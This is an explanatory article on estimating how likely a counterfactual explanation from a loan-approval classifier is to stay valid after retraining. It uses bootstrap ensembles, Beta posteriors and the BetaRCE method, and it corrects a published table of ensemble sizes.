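# Estimating the probability that an explanation survives model change, with bootstrap ensembles and Beta distributions

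## What does it mean for an explanation to survive a model change?

In machine learning, an explanation of a model's decision survives a model change if it still holds for the new version of the model. Banks and insurers retrain their models regularly, and any retraining can make an old explanation false. The probability that an explanation survives is the share of all the models retraining might produce for which it would still hold. *Counterfactual Explanations with Probabilistic Guarantees on Their Robustness to Model Change* (Stępka, Stefanowski and Lango, 2024) estimates that share by retraining the model many times and counting how often the explanation holds. Its method, BetaRCE, works on counterfactual explanations, which tell a person what would have to be different for the decision to be reversed.

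### An applicant, some advice and a new model

A classifier is a function that takes the description of a case and returns one of a fixed set of labels. For example, a bank might use one to label loan applications "approve" or "reject". A training program adjusts the classifier's internal numbers, called parameters, until its outputs match the known outcomes of past applications reasonably well. For each new application, the classifier computes a score between 0 and 1, and the bank approves the loan if the score is at least 0.5. The applications that score exactly 0.5 form the decision boundary.

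The survey *Robust Counterfactual Explanations in Machine Learning* (Jiang, Leofante and colleagues, 2024) uses the example of a fictional applicant who earns £50,000 and wants to borrow £10,000 over 35 months. The model rejects her, and the bank gives her a counterfactual explanation: if her income had been £55,000 and everything else the same, the model would have approved the loan. If M is the model, x₀ her original application and x the altered one, then the counterfactual x is valid if M(x) is the label she wants.

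Explanations of this form go back to *Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box* (Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell, 2017), which describes them in terms of the "closest possible world" in which the outcome differs. In practice, a program searches for the x closest to x₀ that satisfies M(x) ≠ M(x₀), with distance measured, for instance, as the sum of the absolute changes to each feature. A small distance is supposed to mean little effort for the applicant.

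Suppose she needs eight months to reach £55,000, and the bank retrains its model in the meantime. She reapplies with every other detail unchanged, and the new model, M′, rejects x. *A Series of Unfortunate Counterfactual Events* (Ferrario and Loi, 2020) calls this an unfortunate counterfactual event, in which a person follows the advice in full but a retrained model still returns the old answer.

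Wachter and colleagues wanted counterfactuals to help people understand a decision, contest it, and see what to change. After retraining, the counterfactual still helps the applicant understand the decision, since it remains true that M rejected her over her income and would have approved her at £55,000. But its advice about what to change no longer holds for future applications. Wachter and colleagues anticipated this and limited the advice to models that vary little over time or that the bank freezes for the individual. They also suggested that a bank could bind itself by contract to approve anyone who meets the stated terms within a set period. Ferrario and Loi consider it impracticable to stop retraining, and they point out that nobody had worked out how such contracts would operate with hundreds of customers asking for explanations every six months. Without a contract, the applicant's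 outcome depends on what the next model does with x.

### Why models change

The model may change because the data change. The bank collects new applications, corrects errors in old ones, or deletes records when a retention period ends or a customer invokes a privacy law. In *Algorithmic Recourse in the Wild*, Rawal, Kamar and Lakkaraju (2020) found that updating a model with data that have shifted over time, come from a different region or been corrected can invalidate earlier advice.

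Changes to the training process can also produce a different model. Engineers may alter the hyperparameters, which are settings of the training program such as its learning rate, or the architecture, meaning the number and size of a network's layers. Even if they change neither, retraining a neural network on the same data can produce a different model, because training starts from random parameters. The program generates these from a number called the seed, so a different seed gives a different starting point.

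In *Robust to Which Model Change?*, Kostrzewa and Zięba (2026) measured how much these changes matter. They trained five neural networks on each of four tabular datasets (breast cancer diagnosis, diabetes, wine quality and consumer credit). For each network, they built 25 changed versions in each of eight families of model change and counted how many test cases received a different label.

| What changed | Test predictions that changed, on average |
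|---|---|
| Training data resampled (bootstrap) | 4.92% |
| Architecture | 4.69% |
| Random seed | 4.57% |
| 1–10% of training labels flipped | 3.69% |
| Training settings | 3.10% |
| New data added | 2.18% |
| 1–10% of training data deleted | 1.87% |
| Small random changes to the parameters | 0.95% |

A new seed alone thus reverses about one decision in 22, more than twice as many as adding fresh data did in this benchmark.

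### Why the nearest counterfactual is fragile

The closest counterfactuals often fail to survive, even though each family changes fewer than 5% of predictions on average. Kostrzewa and Zięba generated counterfactuals with the search method of Wachter and colleagues and tested them on all eight families. On average, 68% survived on the breast cancer data, 60% on wine quality, 59% on diabetes and 52% on consumer credit.

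The gap arises because most ordinary cases are well away from the decision boundary, so a small shift in the boundary does not change their classification. A search for the nearest counterfactual stops almost as soon as it crosses the boundary, so a small shift can change the classification of the counterfactual it returns.

Suppose our applicant needs an income of £54,900 under M, and that across retrainings the threshold is normally distributed around that value with a standard deviation of £1,000. The £55,000 that the bank advised is enough under M, but it clears the new threshold only 54% of the time. An income of £56,000 clears it 86% of the time, and £57,000 clears it 98% of the time.

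Rawal and colleagues proved that if the boundary moves by a random amount that averages zero, the counterfactual requiring the smaller change has at least as high an expected chance of becoming invalid as the one requiring the larger change. Methods that minimise the required change therefore steer people towards the advice most likely to fail. They also worked out a simple linear case in which the search, once past the boundary, has the same chance of stopping at every step, so the distances by which counterfactuals clear the boundary follow an exponential distribution with rate ρ. If the boundary then moves a distance δ against the applicants, it overtakes every counterfactual that cleared it by less than δ, which is a share 1 − e^(−ρδ) of all the counterfactuals.

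Moving a counterfactual farther from the original input does not always make it safer. In *Consistent Counterfactuals for Deep Models*, Black, Fredrikson and colleagues (2021) changed only the seed or a single training record of deep networks, and up to 94% of counterfactuals failed. In all but one of their comparisons, distance from the original input explained only about 5% of the variation in failure. Moving away from the boundary of a linear model is always safe because the boundary is one flat surface, but a deep network's boundary is folded, so a point that moves away from one fold may approach another. Black and colleagues found that a high score that changes slowly in the surrounding region was a better predictor of survival than distance.

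The 2026 benchmark supports them. One of its methods, APΔS, searches for points that keep their label when the network's parameters change slightly. On three of the four datasets, its counterfactuals were closer to the original cases than those of the Wachter search and survived far more often. On consumer credit, for example, 95% survived, against 52% for Wachter. On breast cancer, the APΔS counterfactuals were also closer but survived less often (59% against 68%). A counterfactual's distance from the original case is therefore loosely related to its chance of surviving a model change.

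### Two other things that "robust" can mean

Researchers use the word "robustness" for several properties of counterfactuals, and survival under model change is only one.

Robustness to input changes concerns the advice one model gives to two similar people, and doesn't involve a later model. If a second applicant earns £50,100 and otherwise resembles the first, the bank should give both similar advice. The survey by Jiang and colleagues treats this largely as a matter of fairness, because earlier work had shown that one can train a network to give a favoured group advice that requires smaller changes.

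Robustness to imperfect execution concerns whether a counterfactual still works when one person follows it only approximately and the model stays the same. A counterfactual might call for a rise of £5,342.04, but nobody can arrange a salary to the penny. Robustness therefore requires that M(x + σ) = M(x) for small deviations σ. These include overshooting, because with a complicated model a salary of £55,100 could in principle fail where £55,000 succeeds.

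In a test of survival under model change, x stays fixed and the model changes. A point deep inside the approved region will often survive both model change and imperfect execution, but surviving one doesn't imply surviving the other. Jiang and colleagues cite work on linear models which found that the two kinds of robustness are independent in general.

They list a fourth kind, robustness to model multiplicity, where several equally accurate models exist and the counterfactual should hold for more than one of them. If one model has already made the decision and the others might replace it, this is almost the same as survival.

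### Admissible models and the survival probability

No counterfactual can survive every conceivable change, since the bank could always switch to a model that rejects everybody. We therefore have to specify which changes count when we claim that a counterfactual survives. Stępka and colleagues do this by defining the admissible models as the probability distribution over all models that could result from completely retraining M, given a list of what may vary. The distribution depends on whether the bank allows only the seed to vary, for example, or also the training data and the number of layers.

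The survival probability p of a counterfactual x is then

p = P(M′(x) = M(x)), where M′ is a random draw from the admissible models.

In words, p is the chance that a randomly retrained model gives x the same label as the original model did. The applicant's data and the advice are fixed, and only the retraining is random. If p is 0.9, nine in ten of the models the bank might end up with would approve her at £55,000, but the bank will use only one of them to assess her. Some papers instead report the complement, 1 − p, such as the invalidation rate of Black and colleagues.

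A survival probability means little without its list of changes, because the same point can have very different values of p under different lists. On the breast cancer data, counterfactuals from the Wachter search survived 96% of the time when Kostrzewa and Zięba made small random changes to the model's parameters, and 50% of the time when they retrained the model with a new seed.

Those percentages are averages over many counterfactuals, while p applies to a single one. An average of 50% could mean that half the applicants have advice that almost always works and the other half have advice that almost never does.

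### Why the model's own confidence will not do

If M gives x a score of 0.9, that does not mean the advice has a 90% chance of surviving retraining, so a bank cannot skip the retraining and read p off the score.

The model's score and the survival probability measure different things. In a well-calibrated model, a score of 0.9 means that about nine in ten applicants with that score repay. The survival probability p is the chance that a retrained model still scores x above 0.5. Suppose the bank retrains ten times, and six of the new models score x above 0.5 while four score it below. The original score is still 0.9, but the best simple estimate of p is 60%. This can happen when the training data include few people like her, so that one training run gives a score of 0.9 and the next gives 0.4. Conversely, a point that scores only 0.6 may keep its label in nearly every retraining if the data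 include plenty of similar records.

The average score of many retrained models is closer to p but is still a different quantity. *A Probabilistic Consensus-Driven Approach for Robust Counterfactual Explanations* (Kostrzewa, Zieba and Stefanowski, 2026) uses this average to guide its search and describes it as the fraction of models that agree on the target class. That description is imprecise, because the same average can come from different numbers of agreeing models. If ten models all score x at 0.6, all ten assign it to the target class. If six score it at 0.95 and four at 0.075, only six do. The average is 0.6 in both cases, so estimating p requires counting the models' decisions.

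### Drawing a bootstrap sample

Counting decisions requires retrained models, but the bank has only one file of past applications. The bootstrap, a resampling technique that Bradley Efron introduced in 1979, can produce any number of variants of that file.

The program picks a record at random, copies it into a new file, and puts the original back before picking again. It repeats this until the new file is as long as the old one. From five applications A, B, C, D and E it might draw B, D, B, A, D, which gives a file with two copies of B, two of D, one of A, and neither C nor E. The program has to put each record back, because otherwise five draws would only return the old file in a different order.

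A bootstrap sample from a large file contains about 63% of the distinct records. With n records, a single draw misses a given record with probability 1 − 1/n, and all n draws miss it with probability (1 − 1/n)ⁿ. As n grows, this approaches 1/e, or about 0.368. A bootstrap sample from a file of 10,000 applications therefore contains roughly 6,320 different ones. About 37% of the originals are missing, another 37% appear once, 18% appear twice, and the remaining 8% appear three or more times.

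The bank's file is itself a sample. A different year of business with the same kind of customers would have produced a somewhat different file, and so a somewhat different model. The bank cannot rerun the year, so it resamples the file and trains a new model on each version. These models form a bootstrap ensemble. In the bootstrap experiments of Stępka and colleagues, the architecture stays the same and only the data vary. Kostrzewa and Zięba also kept the original seed, so any difference between their models came from the resampling. Resampling alone changed more predictions than any other family in their table.

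Bootstrap ensembles are better known from random forests, where the models decide by majority vote. Here the bank keeps its original model M for decisions and uses the ensemble only to estimate p. It runs x through each retrained model, and the share of models that return an approval is the estimate. With a few dozen models, that share could easily be off by several percentage points, so BetaRCE uses a Beta distribution to describe a range of plausible values for p.

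## How do retrained models yield a distribution over the survival probability?

BetaRCE counts the retrained models for which the counterfactual is still valid and uses that count to calculate a probability distribution over the survival probability p. It then takes a value from the lower end of this distribution as a cautious estimate of p. The calculation does not depend on the method used to find the counterfactual.

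### The verification algorithm

The user chooses the number of retrained models k, the smallest acceptable survival probability δ, and the confidence α, which is the required probability that the survival probability p exceeds δ. The procedure also needs a prior, which is a distribution over p before the program has tested any model.

Every distribution in the procedure belongs to the Beta family. A Beta distribution is a curve over the range from 0 to 1, and two positive numbers, a and b, determine its shape. Its mean is a/(a + b). Raising a moves the curve towards 1, raising b moves it towards 0, and raising both makes it narrower.

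Stępka and colleagues set out the test as a short loop:

1. Start with a = 0.5 and b = 0.5. This is the Jeffreys prior, a common default for yes-or-no data.
2. Draw a model M′ from the admissible models and compute M′(x).
3. If M′(x) is the label that the explanation promised, add 1 to a. Otherwise add 1 to b.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 for all k models.
5. Find the value that a Beta(a, b) variable exceeds with probability α. This is the (1 − α) quantile of the distribution, and it serves as the lower bound on p.
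6. Accept x if the lower bound is at least δ.

Suppose the first three models approve, reject and approve. The pair (a, b) then goes from (0.5, 0.5) to (1.5, 0.5), (1.5, 1.5) and (2.5, 1.5). The order of the results doesn't affect the final pair. If z of the k models return the promised label, the loop ends with Beta(a + z, b + k − z), where a and b are the starting values.

In Python's SciPy library, `beta.ppf(1 - alpha, a + z, b + k - z)` computes the bound. SciPy's `interval` function is easy to use by mistake. Set to 95%, it cuts 2.5% off each end of the distribution, so its lower end is a stricter bound than the 5% quantile that BetaRCE uses.

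Stępka and colleagues call a counterfactual δ-robust if its true survival probability p is at least δ, which nobody can confirm with a finite number of models. They call it (δ, α)-robust if, given the models tested so far, the probability that p exceeds δ is greater than α. They compare this with "probably approximately correct" learning, in which a learning program must, with high probability, find a rule that is nearly right. Here α corresponds to "probably" and δ to "approximately".

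Unlike δ-robustness, which depends only on x and the admissible models, (δ, α)-robustness also depends on which k models the bank happens to draw, so two correctly run tests of the same advice can disagree.

### Deriving the update

The rule of adding 1 to a or b follows from Bayes' theorem. Each retrained model either keeps the promised label or does not, and it keeps it with probability p. A variable with two outcomes like this has a Bernoulli distribution. Write Xᵢ = 1 if model i keeps the label and Xᵢ = 0 if it does not. If the draws are independent, the probability of one particular sequence of results is the product of the individual probabilities. Each survival contributes a factor p and each failure a factor 1 − p, so

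P(X₁, …, Xₖ | p) = pᶻ(1 − p)ᵏ⁻ᶻ.

This expression, as a function of p, is the likelihood, which measures how well each value of p accounts for the results. For example, 31 survivals and one failure are about 59 times as probable if p is 0.97 as if p is 0.8.

The prior has the density

f(p) = pᵃ⁻¹(1 − p)ᵇ⁻¹ / B(a, b),

where B(a, b) is the constant that makes the area under the curve equal to 1. Bayes' theorem says that the posterior, the distribution of p after seeing the results, is proportional to the likelihood times the prior:

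f(p | X₁, …, Xₖ) ∝ pᶻ(1 − p)ᵏ⁻ᶻ × pᵃ⁻¹(1 − p)ᵇ⁻¹ = pᵃ⁺ᶻ⁻¹(1 − p)ᵇ⁺ᵏ⁻ᶻ⁻¹.

This is again a Beta density, with a + z in place of a and b + k − z in place of b. The Beta distribution is called the conjugate prior of the Bernoulli distribution because multiplying the two always gives another Beta. The prior therefore has the same effect as results collected before the program started. The Jeffreys prior is equivalent to half a survival and half a failure.

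Let F be the cumulative distribution function of the posterior, so that F(δ) is the probability that p is at most δ. Then x is (δ, α)-robust if 1 − F(δ) > α, or equivalently F(δ) < 1 − α. Applying the inverse of F to both sides gives F⁻¹(1 − α) > δ, where F⁻¹(1 − α) is the (1 − α) quantile of the posterior. In its last step, the algorithm can therefore either compute this quantile and compare it with δ, or compute the probability that p exceeds δ and compare that with α.

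### What the plain fraction leaves out

The fraction z/k does not show how many models produced it. Nine survivals out of 10 and 90 out of 100 both give 0.9, but the larger sample gives a more precise estimate of p.

| Result | z/k | Posterior mean | Lower bound (α = 0.95) | Central 90% range |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 9 of 10 | 0.90 | 0.864 | 0.669 | 0.67 to 0.98 |
| 90 of 100 | 0.90 | 0.896 | 0.842 | 0.84 to 0.94 |

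The centres are close together, but the lower bounds differ by 17 percentage points. If p were only 0.7, a bank would see exactly nine survivals in 10 about 12% of the time, so nine survivals in 10 do not rule out a value that low. It would see exactly 90 in 100 with a probability of about one in a million. Although the fraction is the same, a bank with a required level of 0.8 should accept the advice that 90 of 100 models approved and reject the advice that nine of 10 approved.

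The Beta distribution over p is a second-order distribution, meaning a distribution over an unknown probability. It separates two kinds of uncertainty. Training more test models reduces the bank's uncertainty about p. In the table, using ten times as many models narrows the range for p from 31 points to 10. But even if the bank knew that p was exactly 0.9, it could not be sure whether its next model would approve the applicant, and training more test models would not help.

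The textbook error bar around z/k fails badly in the cases that matter most here, such as when every model approves. It extends a multiple of the standard error, √((z/k)(1 − z/k)/k), to either side of z/k. When z = k, the standard error is zero and the error bar shrinks to a single point at 1. We would then conclude with certainty from 32 approvals out of 32 that no retrained model could ever reject the applicant.

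Brown, Cai and DasGupta (2001), in *Interval Estimation for a Binomial Proportion*, showed that the textbook 95% interval is unreliable well beyond this extreme case. With 592 trials and a true probability of 0.005, the interval contains the true value only 79% of the time. The same figure applies at 0.995, because swapping successes and failures gives an equivalent problem. For any fixed number of trials, the chance that the interval contains the true probability falls to zero as that probability approaches 0 or 1. Robust counterfactuals are designed to have survival probabilities near 1, where the interval is least reliable.

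For 40 trials or fewer, Brown and colleagues recommend either the interval from the Jeffreys prior or the Wilson interval, a 1927 formula that needs no prior. Their advice is about two-sided intervals, but BetaRCE uses only the lower end. The advice therefore supports using the Beta calculation but doesn't show how accurate a one-sided bound is.

The same problem arises in testing language models, where each benchmark question is either passed or failed and many specialised benchmarks are small. Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, simulated benchmarks of 3, 10, 30 and 100 questions. They drew 100 true success rates and generated 200 sets of results for each rate and size. Even with 100 questions, the textbook 95% interval contained the true rate only 92.5% of the time. Resampling the observed results also did poorly, and it would not help the bank either,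 because every resample of 32 approvals consists of 32 approvals. Intervals from a Beta posterior came close to their stated level at every size. The simulation favoured them somewhat, because it drew the true rates from the uniform distribution that the Beta method assumed as its prior. But the Wilson interval, which uses no prior, also did well.

### The applicant's case with 32 models

As before, the income our applicant needs varies around £54,900 from one retraining to the next. The bank does not know this and has only a bootstrap ensemble of 32 models. It wants to be 95% confident that its advice has a survival probability of at least 0.9, so δ = 0.9 and α = 0.95. Stępka and colleagues used the same settings in their comparison with other methods, as did Kostrzewa and Zięba in their benchmark.

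The original advice of £55,000 falls far short. Its true survival probability is about 0.54, so a typical ensemble would give around 17 approvals. The posterior would then be Beta(17.5, 15.5), with a lower bound of about 0.39.

Suppose the bank tests £57,000 instead, and all 32 models approve. The loop adds 32 to a and nothing to b, which gives Beta(32.5, 0.5). The mean is 32.5/33, or about 0.985. The 5% quantile is about 0.942, which is above 0.9, so the advice passes. The next table shows what happens if one or two models reject her.

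| Models that approve | Posterior | Posterior mean | Lower bound | Probability that p > 0.9 | Passes at δ = 0.9? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 32 of 32 | Beta(32.5, 0.5) | 0.985 | 0.942 | 99% | Yes |
| 31 of 32 | Beta(31.5, 1.5) | 0.955 | 0.884 | 92% | No |
| 30 of 32 | Beta(30.5, 2.5) | 0.924 | 0.838 | 75% | No |

A single rejection lowers the bound by almost six percentage points and changes the verdict. With these settings, the Beta calculation is therefore equivalent to accepting the advice only if all 32 models agree. Stępka and colleagues also tested a required level of 0.8. At that level, the advice is still accepted with two rejections but not with three, since 29 approvals give a bound just under 0.8.

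The test also rejects good advice fairly often. At £57,000 the applicant's true survival probability is about 0.982, well above the required 0.9, but the chance that 32 independently drawn models all approve her is 0.982³², or about 56%. Exactly one model rejects her in another 33% of cases, and at least two do in the remaining 11%. The bank would therefore turn down this advice 44% of the time because of which models it happened to draw. Failing the test means only that the bank lacks enough evidence that p exceeds 0.9. In the row with 31 approvals, the bank should still think it 92% likely that p is above 0.9.

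### Three numbers that are easy to confuse

When all 32 models approve £57,000, the bank's posterior mean for the survival probability p is 0.985, and its lower bound, a value that p probably exceeds, is 0.942. The true p, which the bank cannot see, is 0.982.

The survival probability p depends only on the advice and the admissible models, so testing more models does not change it.

The posterior mean is the predicted chance that the advice survives the next model. To see why, suppose for a moment that the bank knew p. The next model would then approve the applicant with probability p. Since the bank does not know p, it averages over all the possible values, weighting each by its posterior density:

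P(next model approves) = ∫ p f(p | X₁, …, Xₖ) dp = (a + z)/(a + b + k).

The integral is, by definition, the mean. With the Jeffreys prior, it equals (z + 0.5)/(k + 1). In the 18th century, Laplace derived a similar formula, (z + 1)/(k + 2), which results from a uniform prior. Both formulas move the estimate slightly away from 0 and 1, so an event that has happened every time so far still gets a probability below 1.

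According to the posterior, p exceeds the lower bound of 0.942 with probability 95%. The bound is a cautious estimate of p, not a prediction about the applicant. If she asks how likely the advice is to work after the next retraining, the bank's best answer is 98.5%. Answering 94.2% would understate her chances, and answering 95% would confuse them with the bank's confidence in the bound.

The bound is useful when the bank wants to promise that all the advice it sends out has a survival probability of at least, say, 0.9. The posterior mean is poorly suited to this because high possible values of p offset low ones in the average. After nine approvals from 10 models, the mean is 0.864, which would satisfy a required level of 0.85, even though a good deal of the posterior probability is on values of p below 0.8.

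The posterior mean is the right number for planning. If the bank advises 1,000 applicants and the survival probability of each piece of advice has a posterior mean of 0.985, the bank should expect about 15 pieces of advice to fail at the next retraining. The actual number could be far from 15, because the same new model will assess all 1,000 people. If that model is unusually strict, it will reject many of them together.

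### Training once for every applicant

The bank can draw 32 models once, store them, and run every counterfactual through the same set, because the admissible models depend on the bank's data and training program, not on the application it wants to explain. This avoids training 32 new models for each applicant, which would take an impractical amount of computation. Each applicant still gets her own count z and therefore her own posterior.

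In their benchmark, Kostrzewa and Zięba requested 3,093 counterfactuals across 20 base networks. One ensemble of 32 models for each network comes to 640 models, while a new ensemble for every request would have required 98,976.

BetaRCE still requires considerable training. A bank that uses it trains 33 models instead of one, and has to repeat this whenever it deploys a new model whose decisions it wants to explain. This hardly matters for a small network on tabular data. If one training run takes ten minutes, the 32 extra models take five hours and 20 minutes on one machine, or ten minutes on 32 machines, since the runs are independent. But if one run takes a week on expensive hardware, 32 more may be impractical.

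Reusing the ensemble also correlates the errors in different applicants' bounds. If the 32 stored models happen to approve applicants more readily than retrained models usually do, the bounds will be too high for many applicants at once. Using a fresh ensemble for each applicant would spread such errors more evenly. Reuse doesn't invalidate the calculation for any one fixed counterfactual, but 1,000 bounds from one ensemble are not independent evidence.

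Once the ensemble exists, checking a fixed counterfactual takes 32 predictions and one Beta quantile. The bank can compute the quantiles in advance, because z can take only 33 values, from 0 to 32. Then it only has to count approvals and look up the bound. If the settings require all 32 models to approve, the program can stop at the first rejection.

Most of the queries come from the search for a counterfactual that passes. At each step, BetaRCE tests n candidate points against all k models in the ensemble. Stępka and colleagues count n·k + 1 model evaluations per step, including one for the original model. With 32 models and the 100 candidates per step that Kostrzewa and Zięba used, that is 3,201 evaluations per step.

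Researchers disagree about whether BetaRCE needs a lot of computation. Kostrzewa and colleagues say it does for each explanation, because the search has to query the ensemble at every candidate. Their own method trains 40 bootstrap models, averages their scores on the training data, and uses the averages to train a generative model of the data. The search then queries the generative model instead of the ensemble. The method uses no Beta distribution, and they acknowledge that it offers no formal guarantee like BetaRCE's. It also saved little time, taking about as long as BetaRCE on 500 consumer credit cases.

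The timings in the later benchmark also suggest that the queries take little time for small models. On a laptop, BetaRCE took 0.02 seconds per request on average, excluding the time to train the ensemble. The plain Wachter search, which is not designed for robustness, took 0.006 seconds. APΔS, which tests each candidate against 1,378 random changes to the network's parameters, took 3.9 seconds. These networks had only two hidden layers of 32 units each, so each prediction took almost no time. A larger model takes longer per prediction, and BetaRCE multiplies that time by 32.

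Stępka and colleagues suggest that an auxiliary model could be trained to predict a and b directly from x, replacing the 32 queries with one. That would speed up the search, but the bound would then depend on the auxiliary model's prediction of the ensemble's outputs. A bank could still use such a model to find promising candidates and run the full count on the one it intends to send out.

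## How many retrained models are needed, and what does 95% confidence mean?

Each model in the ensemble has to be trained, so a bank will want to use as few as possible. For a required level of 0.9 at 95% confidence, the minimum is 18, 28 or 29 models, depending on how the bank calculates the lower bound. These numbers differ partly because the calculations use different priors, and partly because "95% confidence" has two meanings.

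### The highest level that k models can certify

The lower bound is highest when all k models return the promised label. The posterior is then Beta(a + k, b), and the highest level that the bank can certify is

δ_max = F⁻¹(1 − α), where F is the cumulative distribution function of Beta(a + k, b).

Stępka and colleagues state this as a theorem, and the proof is short. Suppose one model switches from rejecting the applicant to approving her. This multiplies the posterior density by a constant times p/(1 − p), which grows with p, so probability moves towards higher values of p and every quantile rises. The new distribution is said to stochastically dominate the old one. Switching the remaining rejections one at a time leads to Beta(a + k, b), which therefore has the highest bound.

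This argument works for any prior and any α. The paper's theorem covers only α above 0.5 and whole-number a and b, which excludes the Jeffreys prior that BetaRCE uses.

The theorem is right, but the published proof contains a mistake. Lemma 3 claims that F is larger for the posterior with more survivals, but it is smaller. For example, with a uniform prior and a single test model, the posterior is Beta(2, 1) if the advice survives, with F(x) = x², and Beta(1, 2) if it fails, with F(x) = 2x − x². At x = 0.5 these equal 0.25 and 0.75. The proof goes wrong because it compares the two densities only above 0.5 and then integrates them from 0. The lemma also compares only mirror-image results, such as 20 survivals out of 32 against 12 out of 32, so even with the inequality corrected, it would not show that 32 survivals out of 32 give a higher bound than 31.

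A bank should work out δ_max before it starts a search. With 32 models, the Jeffreys prior and α = 0.95, δ_max is 0.942. If the bank requires 0.95, no counterfactual can pass, however robust it is. BetaRCE's published search loop has no exit for this case, so it would keep widening the search region forever.

### Correcting the published table

To help users choose k, Stępka and colleagues provide a table of δ_max for various k and α. They describe it as assuming prior values of 0.5, which is the Jeffreys prior. But the entries match a different formula:

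((1 − α)/2)^(1/(k + 1)).

This follows from a uniform prior, Beta(1, 1), and a two-sided interval. After k survivals, the posterior is Beta(k + 1, 1), with cumulative distribution function F(x) = x^(k + 1), so its (1 − α) quantile is (1 − α)^(1/(k + 1)). A two-sided interval cuts off only half of 1 − α at the lower end, so its lower bound is ((1 − α)/2)^(1/(k + 1)).

For 20 models and α = 0.95, the formula gives 0.025^(1/21) = 0.839, which matches the table. The correct one-sided bound with the Jeffreys prior is 0.910. Using a two-sided interval explains only part of this gap. In an independent table by Brown and colleagues, the two-sided 95% Jeffreys interval for no successes in 20 trials ends at 0.117, so by symmetry the interval for 20 successes starts at 0.883, which is still above 0.839.

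The next table gives corrected values of δ_max at α = 0.95. The last column uses the Clopper–Pearson bound, a 1934 method that needs no prior. This bound is the value of p at which a result at least as good as the observed one has probability exactly 1 − α. If all k models agree, then pᵏ = 1 − α, so the bound is (1 − α)^(1/k).

| Models, all agreeing | Published entry | Jeffreys prior | Uniform prior | Clopper–Pearson |
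|---|---|---|---|---|
| 12 | 0.753 | 0.855 | 0.794 | 0.779 |
| 20 | 0.839 | 0.910 | 0.867 | 0.861 |
| 28 | 0.881 | 0.934 | 0.902 | 0.899 |
| 36 | 0.905 | 0.948 | 0.922 | 0.920 |
| 60 | 0.941 | 0.969 | 0.952 | 0.951 |
| 100 | 0.964 | 0.981 | 0.971 | 0.970 |

The published entries are conservative. Someone who relied on them would train 35 models to certify a level of 0.9, about twice as many as the Jeffreys prior requires. With a uniform prior, the table's entries for α = 0.9 can still be used as the one-sided bounds for α = 0.95.

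Stępka and colleagues write that they used the formula for δ_max to choose 32 models for a level of 0.9 at 95% confidence, but none of these calculations gives 32. With the Jeffreys prior, 32 is the minimum for 99% confidence.

### Eighteen, 28 or 29 models

At 95% confidence, the smallest ensembles that can certify each level are as follows.

| Required level (δ) | Jeffreys prior | Uniform prior | Clopper–Pearson |
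|---|---|---|---|
| 0.80 | 9 | 13 | 14 |
| 0.90 | 18 | 28 | 29 |
| 0.95 | 38 | 58 | 59 |
| 0.99 | 191 | 298 | 299 |

The last column follows the Rule of Three. If an event has not happened in n trials, 3/n is a good approximation to the 95% upper limit on its probability. Here the event is a failed explanation, so the bank needs about 3/(1 − δ) models, or 30 when δ = 0.9. Tuyl, Gerlach and Mengersen (2009) showed in *The Rule of Three, its Variants and Extensions* that among the common priors meant to express ignorance, only the uniform prior and one proposed by Zellner agree with the rule. Under the Jeffreys prior, the bank needs about 1.92/(1 − δ) models.

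The Clopper–Pearson bound always requires one more retrained model than the uniform prior. Thulin (2013), in *The cost of using exact confidence intervals for a binomial proportion*, explains that the Clopper–Pearson lower bound is the uniform-prior bound with one success removed from the data. The uniform prior is equivalent to having already seen one success and one failure, and the Clopper–Pearson lower bound leaves out that success.

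The Jeffreys and uniform priors are each worth no more than a couple of observations, but the number of retrained models needed can differ by ten depending on which is used. The prior hardly matters when results are mixed. If 17 of 32 models approve, the two priors give lower bounds within a percentage point of each other. The prior matters more when every model approves, because the Jeffreys density is U-shaped, with peaks at 0 and 1. It places 20% of its probability above 0.9 before the bank has tested anything, compared with 10% for the uniform prior. Unanimous approval removes the peak near 0 and leaves the one near 1.

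Winkler, Smith and Fryback (2002), in *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero-Numerator Problems*, studied the opposite case, in which an event such as a drug reaction has never occurred. They used symmetric Beta(a, a) priors, all of which could be considered neutral, and varied a between 0 and 1. With 20 trials, the 95% upper limit on the event's probability ranged from 0.133 down to values arbitrarily close to zero. For a bank with 20 approvals out of 20, the 95% lower limit could therefore be anything from 0.867 to almost 1. They concluded that nobody can call such an analysis objective, and that the prior should reflect what people know.

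One example is a new contrast agent for X-rays. None of the first 167 patients had a serious reaction, while the old agent caused serious reactions in about 15 of every 10,000 patients. The Rule of Three gives an upper limit of 1.8% for the new agent's reaction rate. A prior centred on the old agent's record lowers that limit to 0.11%.

A bank could build a prior in the same way from earlier advice. For example, a Beta(9, 1) prior has a mean of 0.9 and equals a uniform prior plus eight survivals. With this prior, 20 unanimous models would be enough to certify a level of 0.9. But the bank would have to justify those eight survivals, and the low survival rates of the nearest counterfactuals in Kostrzewa and Zięba's benchmark would give them little support.

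### What unanimity costs

A bank that trains the minimum number of models can accept advice only if it remains valid under every model. As the applicant's case showed, this is still true with 32 models and a required level of 0.9. If the models are drawn independently, advice with survival probability p passes with probability p³². Advice with p = 0.97 is well above the required level, yet it fails 62% of the time. Advice with p = 0.9 passes about 3% of the time.

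Training a few more models can lower the chance that good advice passes. With the Jeffreys prior, an ensemble of 18 to 37 models must accept the advice unanimously, so each additional model is another chance for good advice to fail. At 38 models, the bank can tolerate one rejection, and the chance of passing jumps.

| Models | Rejections allowed | Passes if p is just under 0.9 | Passes if p = 0.97 | Passes if p = 0.99 |
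|---|---|---|---|---|
| 18 | 0 | 15% | 58% | 83% |
| 32 | 0 | 3% | 38% | 72% |
| 37 | 0 | 2% | 32% | 69% |
| 38 | 1 | 10% | 68% | 94% |
| 100 | 5 | 6% | 92% | over 99% |

The third column shows how often the bank accepts advice that falls short of the required level. This rate goes up and down because allowing another rejection makes the test easier to pass for good and bad advice alike. The bank can distinguish 0.9 from 0.97 fairly reliably with 100 models, but not with 32. With 32, it avoids bad advice mainly by turning down most of the advice it tests, including much that is good.

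### Two meanings of 95% confidence

If all 18 retrained models approve, the Jeffreys posterior gives a probability of just over 95% that p exceeds 0.9. Advice with p just under 0.9 would still get all 18 approvals 15% of the time. Both figures are correct, because the first is a probability about p given the approvals, while the second is the probability of the approvals given p.

BetaRCE's lower bound is a credible bound, meaning a value that p exceeds with a chosen probability, given the test results and the prior. Suppose a bank tests 1,000 pieces of advice, each on its own 18 models, and their survival probabilities follow the Jeffreys prior. About 132 will pass, and about seven of those, or 5%, will have a p below 0.9, as expected at 95% confidence.

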